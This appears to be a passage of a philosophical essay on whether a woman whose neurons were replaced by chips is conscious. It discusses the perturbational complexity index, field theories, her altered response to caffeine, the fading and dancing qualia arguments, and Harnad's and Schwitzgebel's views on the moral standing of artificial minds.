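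The compression method, named after Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, reads through the digits and makes a cut each time it completes a string that has not occurred before. Take three sequences of 15 digits:

- 000000000000000 gives 2 pieces: 0 and the rest.
- 010101010101010 gives 3 pieces: 0, 1 and the rest.
- 011010011001011 gives 6 pieces: 0, 1, 10, 100, 1100 and 1011.

If the whole table has *L* entries and gives *c* pieces, and *p* is the proportion of entries that are 1, then:

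PCI = *c* × log₂*L* / (*L* × *H*), where *H* = −*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Dividing by *L* × *H* corrects for the size of the table and the number of 1s. If a table has 100,000 entries and a tenth of them are 1s, a count of 1,000 pieces gives a PCI of 0.35 and a count of 600 gives 0.21. The score is high only if the response spreads and differs from region to region, so it is low if the response stays in one place or if every region does the same thing at the same time. Random activity adds little, because the statistical step removes whatever the pulse did not cause.

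*Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* describes the contrast that led to the measure. In people who are awake, the activity from a pulse spreads across the cortex, while in non-REM sleep it stays near the coil. The published scores are:

| Condition | PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep, or anaesthesia with midazolam, xenon or propofol | 0.12–0.31 |
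| Vegetative state (awake with no sign of awareness) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (some signs of awareness) | 0.32–0.49 |

The usual cutoff for the index is 0.31. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* tested it on a new group of 24 people with severe brain injuries, using each patient's highest score across several coil positions. Of the 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 scored above the cutoff. Four of the 11 patients who showed no sign of awareness also scored above it. Those four might have been conscious but unable to show it, or their scores might have been false positives, and no independent test could determine which.

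In a 2015 experiment, volunteers became unresponsive under propofol, xenon or ketamine. Those given propofol or xenon had low complexity scores and remembered nothing afterwards. Those given ketamine scored as high as when they were awake, and described vivid dreams. Xenon and ketamine both inhibit NMDA receptors, so the drugs' shared target did not predict who would have experiences, but the complexity of the brain's response did. This is some of the better evidence that consciousness depends on how a network behaves, though a complex response could be a side effect of whatever consciousness depends on.

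### Disturbing the chips directly

A TMS coil would not make the woman's chips fire, and their currents might not produce a normal EEG. An engineer could avoid both problems by forcing a small group of chips to spike and recording all the others for the next 300 milliseconds. The engineer would repeat this many times, mark each response that stood out from the background, and compress the table as before.

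Her chips copy the firing of her old neurons, so the activity would spread as it did before the operation, and her score should be about the same as when she was awake with her old brain. Someone who thinks chips can't be conscious will therefore call her score misleading. Every person used to set the cutoff had a living brain, and most could later describe what they had experienced. The cutoff has no similar basis for chips. Under propofol, her score would stay high, which would fit with her continuing to talk.

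The PCI score also depends on what the engineer disturbs. In an emulation on an ordinary computer, one could change the simulated voltage of a neuron and follow the effects through the simulated brain, or disturb a transistor and follow the effects through the processor. The first test could give a high score and the second a quite different one, because the same few circuits calculate every neuron in turn. The definition of PCI doesn't settle which test is right. According to integrated information theory, one of the theories behind the index, the physical parts are what matter, and conventional computers are not conscious, whatever they simulate.

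Artificial networks are easy to perturb, as the steering vectors described earlier do to language models. Some researchers have also connected such networks with PCI. *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity* (2016) considers a network that recognises images of hands, all made by moving and rotating one template. It suggests that perturbing trained networks could link PCI to algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) proposes a measure intended to connect PCI with integrated information theory. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on a "consciousness index" to analyse language models. None of this work provides a cutoff for artificial systems, because setting one would require a group of systems already known to be conscious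 and another known not to be.

The test would be hard to apply to a language model anyway. While the model calculates one word, activity passes through its layers in a single direction. A disturbance can return to where it started only in later steps, through the text or through stored results that those steps use. An engineer would have to decide how many words correspond to 300 milliseconds of brain activity, and the score could depend heavily on that choice.

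### Consciousness as a field

According to some theories, consciousness depends on the electromagnetic field that neurons produce. Susan Pockett proposed in 2000 that conscious experiences are identical with certain patterns in the field. In Johnjoe McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information theory of 2002, the field combines information from separate neurons in one physical thing. It also affects neurons that are close to firing, through the ephaptic coupling described earlier. McFadden holds that we are conscious of the information in the field that can influence our actions in this way.

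McFadden therefore has an answer to Shiller that many quantum theories lack, because the field can help to cause the words people use to describe their experience. It is still unclear whether the field affects firing strongly and specifically enough to do this. The theory also has to explain why there is little consciousness in deep sleep, when many neurons fire in step and produce large, slow waves. McFadden can reply that consciousness depends on the information in a field, not its strength, and that a slow, uniform wave carries little information.

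The most familiar objection is that strong outside fields should disturb experience, yet people walk under power lines and lie in MRI scanners without their thoughts being disrupted. McFadden replies that very little of an outside electric field gets into the brain, because the head conducts electricity. Under a large power line the field may be 10,000 V/m, alternating 50 times a second. By the formula for a sphere used earlier, the field inside the head would be about 0.0003 V/m. Even if a standing body raised this fiftyfold, it would be 0.015 V/m, while the brain's own fields can reach a few volts per metre. An MRI scanner's steady magnetic field induces no electric field in someone lying still. TMS does produce a strong field inside the brain and does alter experience, for example by causing flashes of light. But it also makes neurons fire, so the flashes are not evidence for either side.

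Weak conduction into the head can't explain every case. The scanner's switched fields can change by around 25 tesla per second near the head, which induces about 1 V/m around a circle with a radius of 8 centimetres. That is comparable to the brain's own field, yet patients mostly notice the scanner's noise. McFadden can answer that the induced field reverses about a thousand times a second, too fast for membranes to follow, so it barely influences firing. Pockett can't use that answer as easily, because if the field is the experience, its effect on membranes shouldn't matter.

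Direct current stimulation is harder for McFadden to explain. Two electrodes on the scalp pass one or two milliamperes through the head for many minutes, producing up to about 0.5 V/m in the cortex. Membranes have plenty of time to respond, but people mainly report tingling under the electrodes, and the effects on their thinking are small and inconsistent. A field theorist can reply that this field is nearly uniform over short distances, while the brain's own field varies from one cluster of cells to the next. The applied field would then leave the brain's pattern intact, just as adding the same amount of grey to every point on a printed page leaves the words readable. This is a fair reply, but it implies that consciousness depends on the field's pattern, which might be copied in some other medium.

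A better test would disrupt the fine pattern from inside. Karl Lashley and colleagues tried something like this in 1951, when the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler was arguing that currents flowing through the cortex explained perception. They laid strips of gold foil on one monkey's visual cortex and pushed gold pins into another's, which should have short-circuited such currents. Both animals could still tell apart the shapes they had learned. Köhler objected that the metal might have disturbed the currents less than Lashley supposed. The experiment also tested only shape recognition, so Pockett could say that the monkeys' experience changed even though their behaviour did not.

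## Whether a different drug response means a different mind

A change in experience that never shows in behaviour is hard to investigate. The woman's indifference to coffee does show, and it is tempting to argue from it like this:

1. Her chips respond to caffeine differently from the neurons they replaced.
2. A different response to a drug is a functional difference.
3. Functional differences of this kind make a mental difference.
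4. Therefore her mind differs from the one she had before the operation.

The claim that a different drug response means a different mind could mean that the minds differ while the drug is acting, or that they differ even without it. If a woman's brain is replaced by an artificial network that doesn't respond to caffeine, she may be drowsy an hour after a cup of coffee when she would once have been alert. Drowsiness and alertness are states of mind, so her mind is different then. To show that her mind is also different when she has drunk only water, the argument needs the further premise that minds which would differ under a drug also differ without it.

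### People, mice and implants

Late in pregnancy, the body can take 15 hours to clear half a dose of caffeine instead of the usual five, mainly because a liver enzyme works more slowly. A pregnant woman who can no longer drink coffee after lunch responds differently to it because of her liver, which affects only how much caffeine reaches her brain and for how long. The first premise therefore has to be about the brain's response to a given concentration of the drug. That premise is still true of the woman with the chips, because caffeine reaches them and does nothing.

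About one person in a few thousand lacks a working form of the enzyme that breaks down suxamethonium, a drug that anaesthetists use to relax muscles. The drug normally wears off within ten minutes, but these people can stay paralysed for hours. Most of them don't know they lack the enzyme until they need an operation. If this counts as a functional difference, because their blood fails to do something that other people's blood does, then the third premise is false, since the missing enzyme makes no difference to their minds before they receive the drug.

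Mice with altered brains are closer to the woman's case. Geneticists have bred mice with a single amino acid changed in one subunit of the GABA-A receptor, near the place where propofol binds. GABA still works on the altered receptor, and without drugs these mice are hard to tell from ordinary mice. But they still pull a paw away from a pinch after a dose of propofol that would stop an ordinary mouse from doing so. Most mice that lack the whole subunit die soon after birth, and the survivors have seizures. So a receptor can lose its sensitivity to a drug and still do its everyday work.

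The nearest animal parallel to the woman is a mouse without A2A adenosine receptors, because caffeine does not keep it awake. Such mice live fairly normal lives, but even without caffeine they are more anxious than other mice and slower to react to pain, and the males are more aggressive. Some of these differences may come from growing up without the receptor rather than from lacking it now, but the receptor clearly does more than let caffeine keep mice awake.

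An electromagnetic pulse is an easier case than a drug. Some people with Parkinson's disease have a stimulator that suppresses their tremor through electrodes deep in the brain. If a strong pulse disabled it, the tremor could return within minutes. A person without an implant isn't vulnerable in this way, but nobody would conclude that the two have different kinds of mind. Although the stimulator may well affect its wearer's mood, its vulnerability to a pulse does not.

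| Case | Where the difference lies | Mental difference without the drug or pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Slow clearance of caffeine | Liver | None from this cause |
| No working enzyme for suxamethonium | Blood | None |
| Mouse with an altered GABA-A receptor | Near where propofol binds | None obvious from its behaviour |
| Mouse without A2A receptors | A receptor in daily use | More anxiety and aggression, slower reactions to pain |
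| Person with a brain stimulator | Electronics | None from its vulnerability to a pulse |

The extra premise is therefore false as a general rule. A different drug response only sometimes comes with a mental difference when the drug is absent.

### What differs before the coffee

The woman's chips have no adenosine to make her sleepy, but by assumption they fire just as her neurons would have on an ordinary day, so she still yawns at about eleven. Something in the chips, perhaps a simple clock, must be reproducing adenosine's effect on their firing.

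Her surgeons could test how well the clock does this job without giving her any drug, by keeping her awake for 30 hours. In a living brain, the pressure to sleep would keep building. Chips that relied only on a clock might let her feel fresh the next morning. If so, they would be missing part of what adenosine normally does, and her mind would differ from her old one after any bad night. If she were as tired as she would have been with her old brain, the chips would be more like the altered GABA-A receptor, which does not respond to a drug but otherwise works normally. Her response to coffee was a good reason to run this test, but the surgeons could not have predicted the result from it.

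One objection is that a disposition can be part of a mind. A person who speaks French still knows it when asleep, and a short-tempered man is short-tempered even on a calm day. So perhaps being kept awake by coffee is also a mental trait, which the woman has already lost. But a short-tempered man loses his temper because he takes a remark as an insult, whereas caffeine works on people whatever they think about it. Being sensitive to caffeine is more like being easy to knock out with a punch. The distinction is not sharp, though, because if a man turns cruel whenever he drinks, his family may reasonably take that as evidence of what he is like sober. The woman's friends might likewise miss how funny she was after two glasses of wine.

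### Fading qualia

None of this settles whether the woman feels anything. The best-known argument that she does comes from Chalmers, who defends the principle of organizational invariance. It holds that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, described in enough detail, has exactly the same experiences. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, so a sleeping twin does not share your organisation in this sense, however similar the two brains are. Chalmers means the principle as a law of nature, so it allows that a duplicate without experience is conceivable.

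Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red, *qualia*. The fading qualia argument assumes that the principle is false and tries to derive something very hard to believe:

1. Suppose that Robot, a system made of silicon chips, has the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn that person's brain into a copy of Robot's by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same local job. The organisation, and therefore the behaviour, would stay the same throughout.
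3. Somewhere along the way, experience must either stop suddenly or fade.
4. If it stopped suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, could wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. No known fundamental law has a jump like that.
5. If it faded, someone halfway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would be dimly conscious. At a basketball game, he might see pale pink instead of the players' bright red and hear the crowd as a distant rumble.
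6. Joe would still say that the red was bright and the noise loud. In so far as beliefs depend on how the brain functions, he would believe it too. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
7. This is very implausible, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

John Searle imagined a different version of step 6, in which the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that no part of the system could produce this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and the chips are doing what the parts they replaced did. Some people with brain damage do go blind and sincerely deny it, a condition known as Anton syndrome, but their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is assumed to be intact.

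### Dancing qualia

The fading argument leaves open whether Robot is conscious but sees blue where a person sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers compares the brains in the series at intervals of 10 per cent. Red cannot turn into blue through ten changes that are each too small to notice, so two neighbouring brains must have noticeably different experiences even though only a tenth of their parts differ.

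Suppose surgeons build a silicon copy of that tenth and install it as a backup in the head of the person who sees red. A switch connects either the neurons or the silicon copy to the rest of the brain. The person looks at an apple and flips the switch back and forth. If the material affects the experience, the apple looks red, then blue, then red again. But both circuits do the same job, so the person notices nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, because the change is large and happens while the person is paying attention to the apple.

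Chalmers admits that his dancing qualia argument has small gaps. It cannot rule out a difference too slight to notice, or one at the unattended edge of the visual field. A silicon system that ran much faster or slower than a brain would also need adjusting before anyone could swap the circuits. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now thinks the fading qualia argument is the stronger of the two.

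### Half a brain under an anaesthetic

Both arguments depend on behaviour and organisation staying the same while the material changes. Suppose that half of Joe's neurons are now chips and an anaesthetist gives him propofol, which acts directly only on the remaining neurons. The effect depends on which half the surgeons replaced. If the chips are in the regions that produce speech and the neurons are in those that understand it, Joe might keep talking but not understand questions. If it is the other way round, he might understand a question but be unable to answer.

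| System | Without propofol | With propofol | Conscious under propofol if organisation is what matters | Conscious under propofol if living neurons are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | Talks normally | Does not respond | Probably not | Probably not |
| Half chips | Talks normally | Disturbed in some way | Perhaps partly | Perhaps partly, at most |
| All chips | Talks normally | Talks normally | Yes | No |

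Fading experience would be strange without the drug because all the systems in the series behave alike. Under the drug, behaviour varies along the series, so experience can vary too without leaving a rational person massively mistaken about it. Chalmers says that fading is familiar when functioning changes with it. Someone falling asleep doesn't usually believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. If Joe insisted under propofol that everything looked vivid, one could compare him to a patient with Anton syndrome, because his brain would no longer be working properly.

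Caffeine has the same effect on the dancing argument. If the woman's surgeons had installed a switch halfway through her operation and she had flipped it an hour after drinking coffee, she might have felt sleepier with the chips than with the neurons. That would be a fault in the chips, but it would not be paradoxical, because she would have noticed the change in her experience.

Because of the drug, the arguments do not apply to these cases. Searle suggests a similar case, in which silicon implants might slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers replies that the principle does not apply to a system that fails to copy the original's organisation.

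It is less clear whether the drugged case also weakens the arguments for an undrugged brain. Chalmers requires a level of detail fine enough to fix the system's behavioural dispositions, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably enough. But a tendency to lie awake after coffee is a behavioural disposition. If it counts, the woman's chips never had the same organisation as her neurons, even on days when she drank no coffee, and the principle strictly does not apply to her.

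Chalmers has two ways to respond. He could require the chips to copy the missing chemistry too, just as he says surgeons would have to replace glial cells if those turned out to matter. The principle would then cover more elaborate chips, but not the ones she has. Or he could leave caffeine off the list of inputs and run the argument for an ordinary evening at the basketball game. This seems reasonable, because the absurdity in step 6 comes from what Joe is saying and thinking at the game, and would be just as great if caffeine didn't keep him awake.

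So the arguments are as strong as they were for the undrugged case, provided that the chips do the everyday work of the chemistry they replace. The 30-hour test would be one way to check whether they do. But the arguments can't show from her normal speech that she would be conscious under propofol, because they apply only to brains that work the same way.

### Whose introspection is working?

Ned Block rejects step 6. As Mogensen explains, Block thinks it natural to say that something is wrong with Joe, since the processes he uses to observe his own experience are misfiring completely. Chalmers had said that Joe's processes work as well as the original person's, because the two are functionally alike. Block objects that this begs the question by assuming that only functional organisation can determine whether a process is working properly, which a biological view denies.

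Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that gradual replacement may be a case where we should expect introspection to fail. The chips are designed to produce the same reports as the neurons they replace, so the patient will say "I'm still conscious" whether or not it is true.

This is a good reason not to count the woman's testimony as proof. But it also creates a difficulty for Block's side, much like the one Shiller raised for quantum theories. A living brain's organisation would produce the same words even if neurons had no experience, so anyone who dismisses the reports from the chips has to explain why reports from neurons deserve more trust. A biological theorist can say that in living people the experience is part of what causes the report. That is coherent, but it means we can believe what we say about ourselves only because we are lucky enough to be made of the right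 material.

Mogensen accepts that the argument needs a firmer basis here, though he would not be surprised if someone found one. In his own reply, he denies that experience has to fade or stop suddenly, without disputing Chalmers's assumption about introspection. He compares Joe's brain to a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that a bronze statue stands on the pedestal, but it is never a bronze of some other philosopher.

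Suppose the experience of seeing the game is a particular pattern of *brain* activity. As the surgeons work, the pattern keeps its shape, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing carrying it counts as a brain. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether Joe sees the original bright red or nothing at all, but he isn't seeing pale pink. Nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about their experience, so step 6 never arises.

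Some theories of vagueness allow a statement to be partly true, which makes the change gradual. Suppose the reasonable places to draw the line for "brain" run from 30 to 70 per cent replacement, all equally good. With half the neurons replaced, Joe still has a brain according to half of these lines, so "Joe sees bright red" is half true. At 60 per cent it is a quarter true, and beyond 70 per cent it is false.

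Many philosophers, including Chalmers, think that consciousness cannot have borderline cases. Mogensen replies that consciousness evolved through many small steps, so a sharp boundary between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one is hard to believe. For readers who think that every vague word has a hidden sharp boundary, he offers an analogy. If you copy out a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks in fainter and fainter pencil, it still describes bright yellow socks until it becomes illegible. Similarly, an experience might stay fully vivid until the brain activity carrying it can no longer support any experience.

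The reply is weakest if the surgeons first replace all the neurons that handle vision and leave the rest. One would expect a biological theorist to say that Joe has gone blind but can still hear the crowd. If so, Joe is badly wrong about his experience, because he goes on admiring the uniforms, and Chalmers's argument works again. To avoid this, Mogensen relies on *holism*, the view that a part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. The activity in Joe's hearing regions then produces an experience only as part of a pattern across the whole brain, and that pattern is now partly silicon. Either Joe has the whole experience, including sight, or he has none of it, or there is no definite answer.

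This is hard to accept, because it means that chips in the visual cortex could cast doubt on whether someone experiences the smell of popcorn. But Chalmers can't easily object, since he accepts holism himself, with some caveats. Others reject holism because they think activity at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, whether or not the person can report it. They already have a reason to doubt that rational people always know what they are experiencing. Mogensen concludes that the fading argument has important weaknesses, but he doesn't claim to have shown that silicon can't be conscious.

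### A brain that fails only in a scanner

In a 2013 online discussion, a contributor named Meeker asked Stathis Papaioannou, who was defending Chalmers, what would happen if the replacement were "just slightly different", or different only in rare circumstances, such as inside an MRI scanner. Meeker thought such a difference very likely. Papaioannou replied that the person's consciousness would then be different in those circumstances. He said an artificial brain would be like any other prosthesis, which may work well in most situations but fail beyond a certain limit.

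Papaioannou's answer sensibly separates a difference under special conditions from a difference now. A man whose artificial hip would give way on a ski slope can still walk to the shops. But the answer also limits what anyone can claim for the prosthesis. He said its makers would specify the circumstances in which it had to work. A specification that left out every drug would describe a much less complete replacement than one that left out only MRI scanners, because people spend far more time under the influence of coffee and wine than inside a scanner.

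Meeker also asked how a patient could compare the red they see now with the red they saw before the operation. Papaioannou answered that a real change would show up somehow. For example, a newly colour-blind person would fail a colour test or say that things looked different. He said he wouldn't care if his own red and green swapped places every Wednesday and he never noticed.

Papaioannou holds that a change that makes neither an objective nor a subjective difference isn't a change at all. This goes further than Chalmers, who says that a large unnoticed change in experience is very implausible. Block would probably accept Papaioannou's claim but ask what "subjective" means. If it means what the person can report, the claim assumes the conclusion. If it means what the person feels, the feeling could differ without anyone reporting it.

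### What each view of the mind implies

According to an input-output functionalist such as Pelczar, the woman's mind matches her old one until she drinks coffee, differs from it while the caffeine affects her, and matches it again once the caffeine wears off. This assumes that caffeine is not itself an input. If it were, the two brains would have had slightly different input-output properties all along. An electromagnetic pulse that destroys the chips makes no difference to her mind before it strikes.

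Mainstream functionalists need to know more about how the chips work before they can say whether her mind is different. If feeling tired is whatever state builds up during long hours awake, makes it hard to concentrate and ends with sleep, then a chip has to track how long and how hard she has been awake. It doesn't have to respond to caffeine, which isn't part of that description. But a chip that doesn't respond to caffeine is more likely to lack some of adenosine's other functions. On this view, her response to coffee is evidence about her mind, just as a failed eye test can be evidence of disease elsewhere in the body. Cao, who doubts that anything very unlike a neuron could do all of a neuron's jobs, would expect many such failures.

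On a biological view, consciousness needs living tissue, so the woman's chips already settle whether she is conscious, however she responds to coffee. The mouse without A2A receptors doesn't respond to caffeine either, but it is a living animal and nobody thinks it lacks consciousness. If the surgeons fitted the woman's chips with a caffeine sensor and simulated receptors, she would lie awake after coffee, but her brain would still consist of chips.

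Block defends a view of this type in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026). *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about his article, explains that he distinguishes the computational roles in a brain from the "subcomputational" biological processes that fill them. He suggests that these processes may be necessary for consciousness. Critics can answer that the processes are computations at a finer level. Block responds that anyone who keeps looking at finer levels will eventually reach something that is not a computation. That is also true of a laptop, so he needs a further reason to think that the lowest levels matter in a brain. His reply to Anil Seth, due to appear this year, extends his doubts beyond AI to "perhaps some invertebrates". A view of this kind could therefore exclude some animals with neurons while including others.

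In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Seth connects consciousness with life itself. Gardels (2026) puts this view more bluntly in his title, *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson emphasise *autopoiesis*, the way living things continually rebuild their own parts and maintain a boundary between themselves and their surroundings. A neuron replaces most of its proteins within weeks, but the woman's chips replace none of their parts, although the rest of her body is still alive. Seth's view therefore gives a reason to doubt that her chips support experience, but that reason doesn't depend on how they respond to coffee.

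Schwitzgebel is not persuaded by either side. He finds autopoiesis appealing because it would explain why a living thing has interests and a point of view, but says its defenders haven't explained why a system without it couldn't also be conscious. He also thinks a machine could have a basic form of it, such as a solar-powered robot that seeks out sunlight, throws away its faulty parts, builds new ones and fends off intruders. He doubts the replacement argument because it relies on reports that we can't trust, and because Cao's work suggests that the required chips are probably impossible.

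Schwitzgebel does think some flexibility about materials is likely. The observable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if Earth alone had conscious life. Conscious beings elsewhere probably don't share the fine details of our nervous system. Their bodies might run on hydraulics or on light passing through tiny tubes. One can extend this argument to drugs. Such an alien would almost certainly have no adenosine receptors, so if it is conscious, consciousness doesn't require a response to caffeine. But Schwitzgebel adds that this doesn't show that silicon would work. Perhaps every conscious species shares some unknown feature that chips lack.

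### Nine friends

People will have to decide how to treat the woman long before anyone settles this question. In Harnad's thought experiment about such a decision, you learn that nine close friends you have known for 40 years are all artificial. All of them pass T3, the test of everything a body outwardly does. Three have insides that are nothing like ours. Three more work internally as we do but have synthetic parts. The last three are made of the same molecules as we are and differ only in their designers' theories of physics.

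All nine cry when you hurt them, although three don't bleed and three bleed the wrong kind of blood. Harnad argues that none of them can safely be stripped of their civil rights. We can't observe another mind directly, so we judge one another by what we do, and all nine do everything that people do. He allows that chemistry might help engineers, because perhaps nobody can build a machine that passes T3 without something like serotonin, but he would still judge the machine by whether it passed.

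Harnad applies the same reasoning to brain scans. A doctor might see activity in one small nucleus of a comatose patient's brain and take it as a sign that the patient is conscious. The sign is worth trusting only if earlier patients with the same activity woke up and repeated what people had said at their bedside. No patient with chips has confirmed a sign in this way, so we can't conclude from a missing receptor that a friend feels nothing.

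The woman is slightly harder to classify than the nine. Harnad's T3 compares a candidate with people in general, and some people sleep soundly after an espresso. She can therefore do the same without failing, although she would fail if she were compared with her former self. An operation would distinguish her from everyone else, because nobody else can keep talking after a full dose of propofol. Even then, it would be odd to take away her rights for it. People who stay paralysed for hours after suxamethonium also have a very rare drug response, and the hospital only has to record it in their notes.

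A defender of a biological view might answer that Harnad's story is persuasive only because of the 40 years of friendship. We evolved to recognise minds in other people, and a machine that imitates people well enough will trigger the same reactions even if it has no mind. Harnad concedes in a footnote that our ability to recognise minds could mislead us about artefacts, and in one case he lets an argument overrule it. If a lifelong pen pal turned out to be only a computer running a program, he would conclude that it had no mind, because Searle could run the same program by hand and understand nothing. He exempts robots because a body is not a program, and nobody could stand in for one and report back. That protects robots from Searle's argument, but it isn't evidence that they feel.

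So the case for the nine rests largely on the harm a mistake could do. Harnad points out that wrongly denying a friend's feelings would make no difference to most of us but a very large one to the friend. The opposite mistake can also do harm. Schwitzgebel notes that if artificial systems are conscious, we may sometimes have to save them instead of humans in an emergency, accept their votes and give up the right to shut them down. If they feel nothing, people would be making those sacrifices for nobody. His worry concerns machines that companies could manufacture by the million. It applies much less to one woman who had all her rights before the operation, and whose friends would lose very little by continuing to respect them.

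Anyone who wants to deny her moral standing also has to show that it depends on consciousness. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen describes moral standing as mattering morally for your own sake, which most people assume requires the capacity to feel. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) argues that if getting what you want is good for you in itself, then some beings without any consciousness can have lives that go well or badly. The woman wanted to go back to her job and her friends, and by any functional standard she still does. If Mogensen is right, ignoring those wishes could wrong her even if the operation had left her with no experience.
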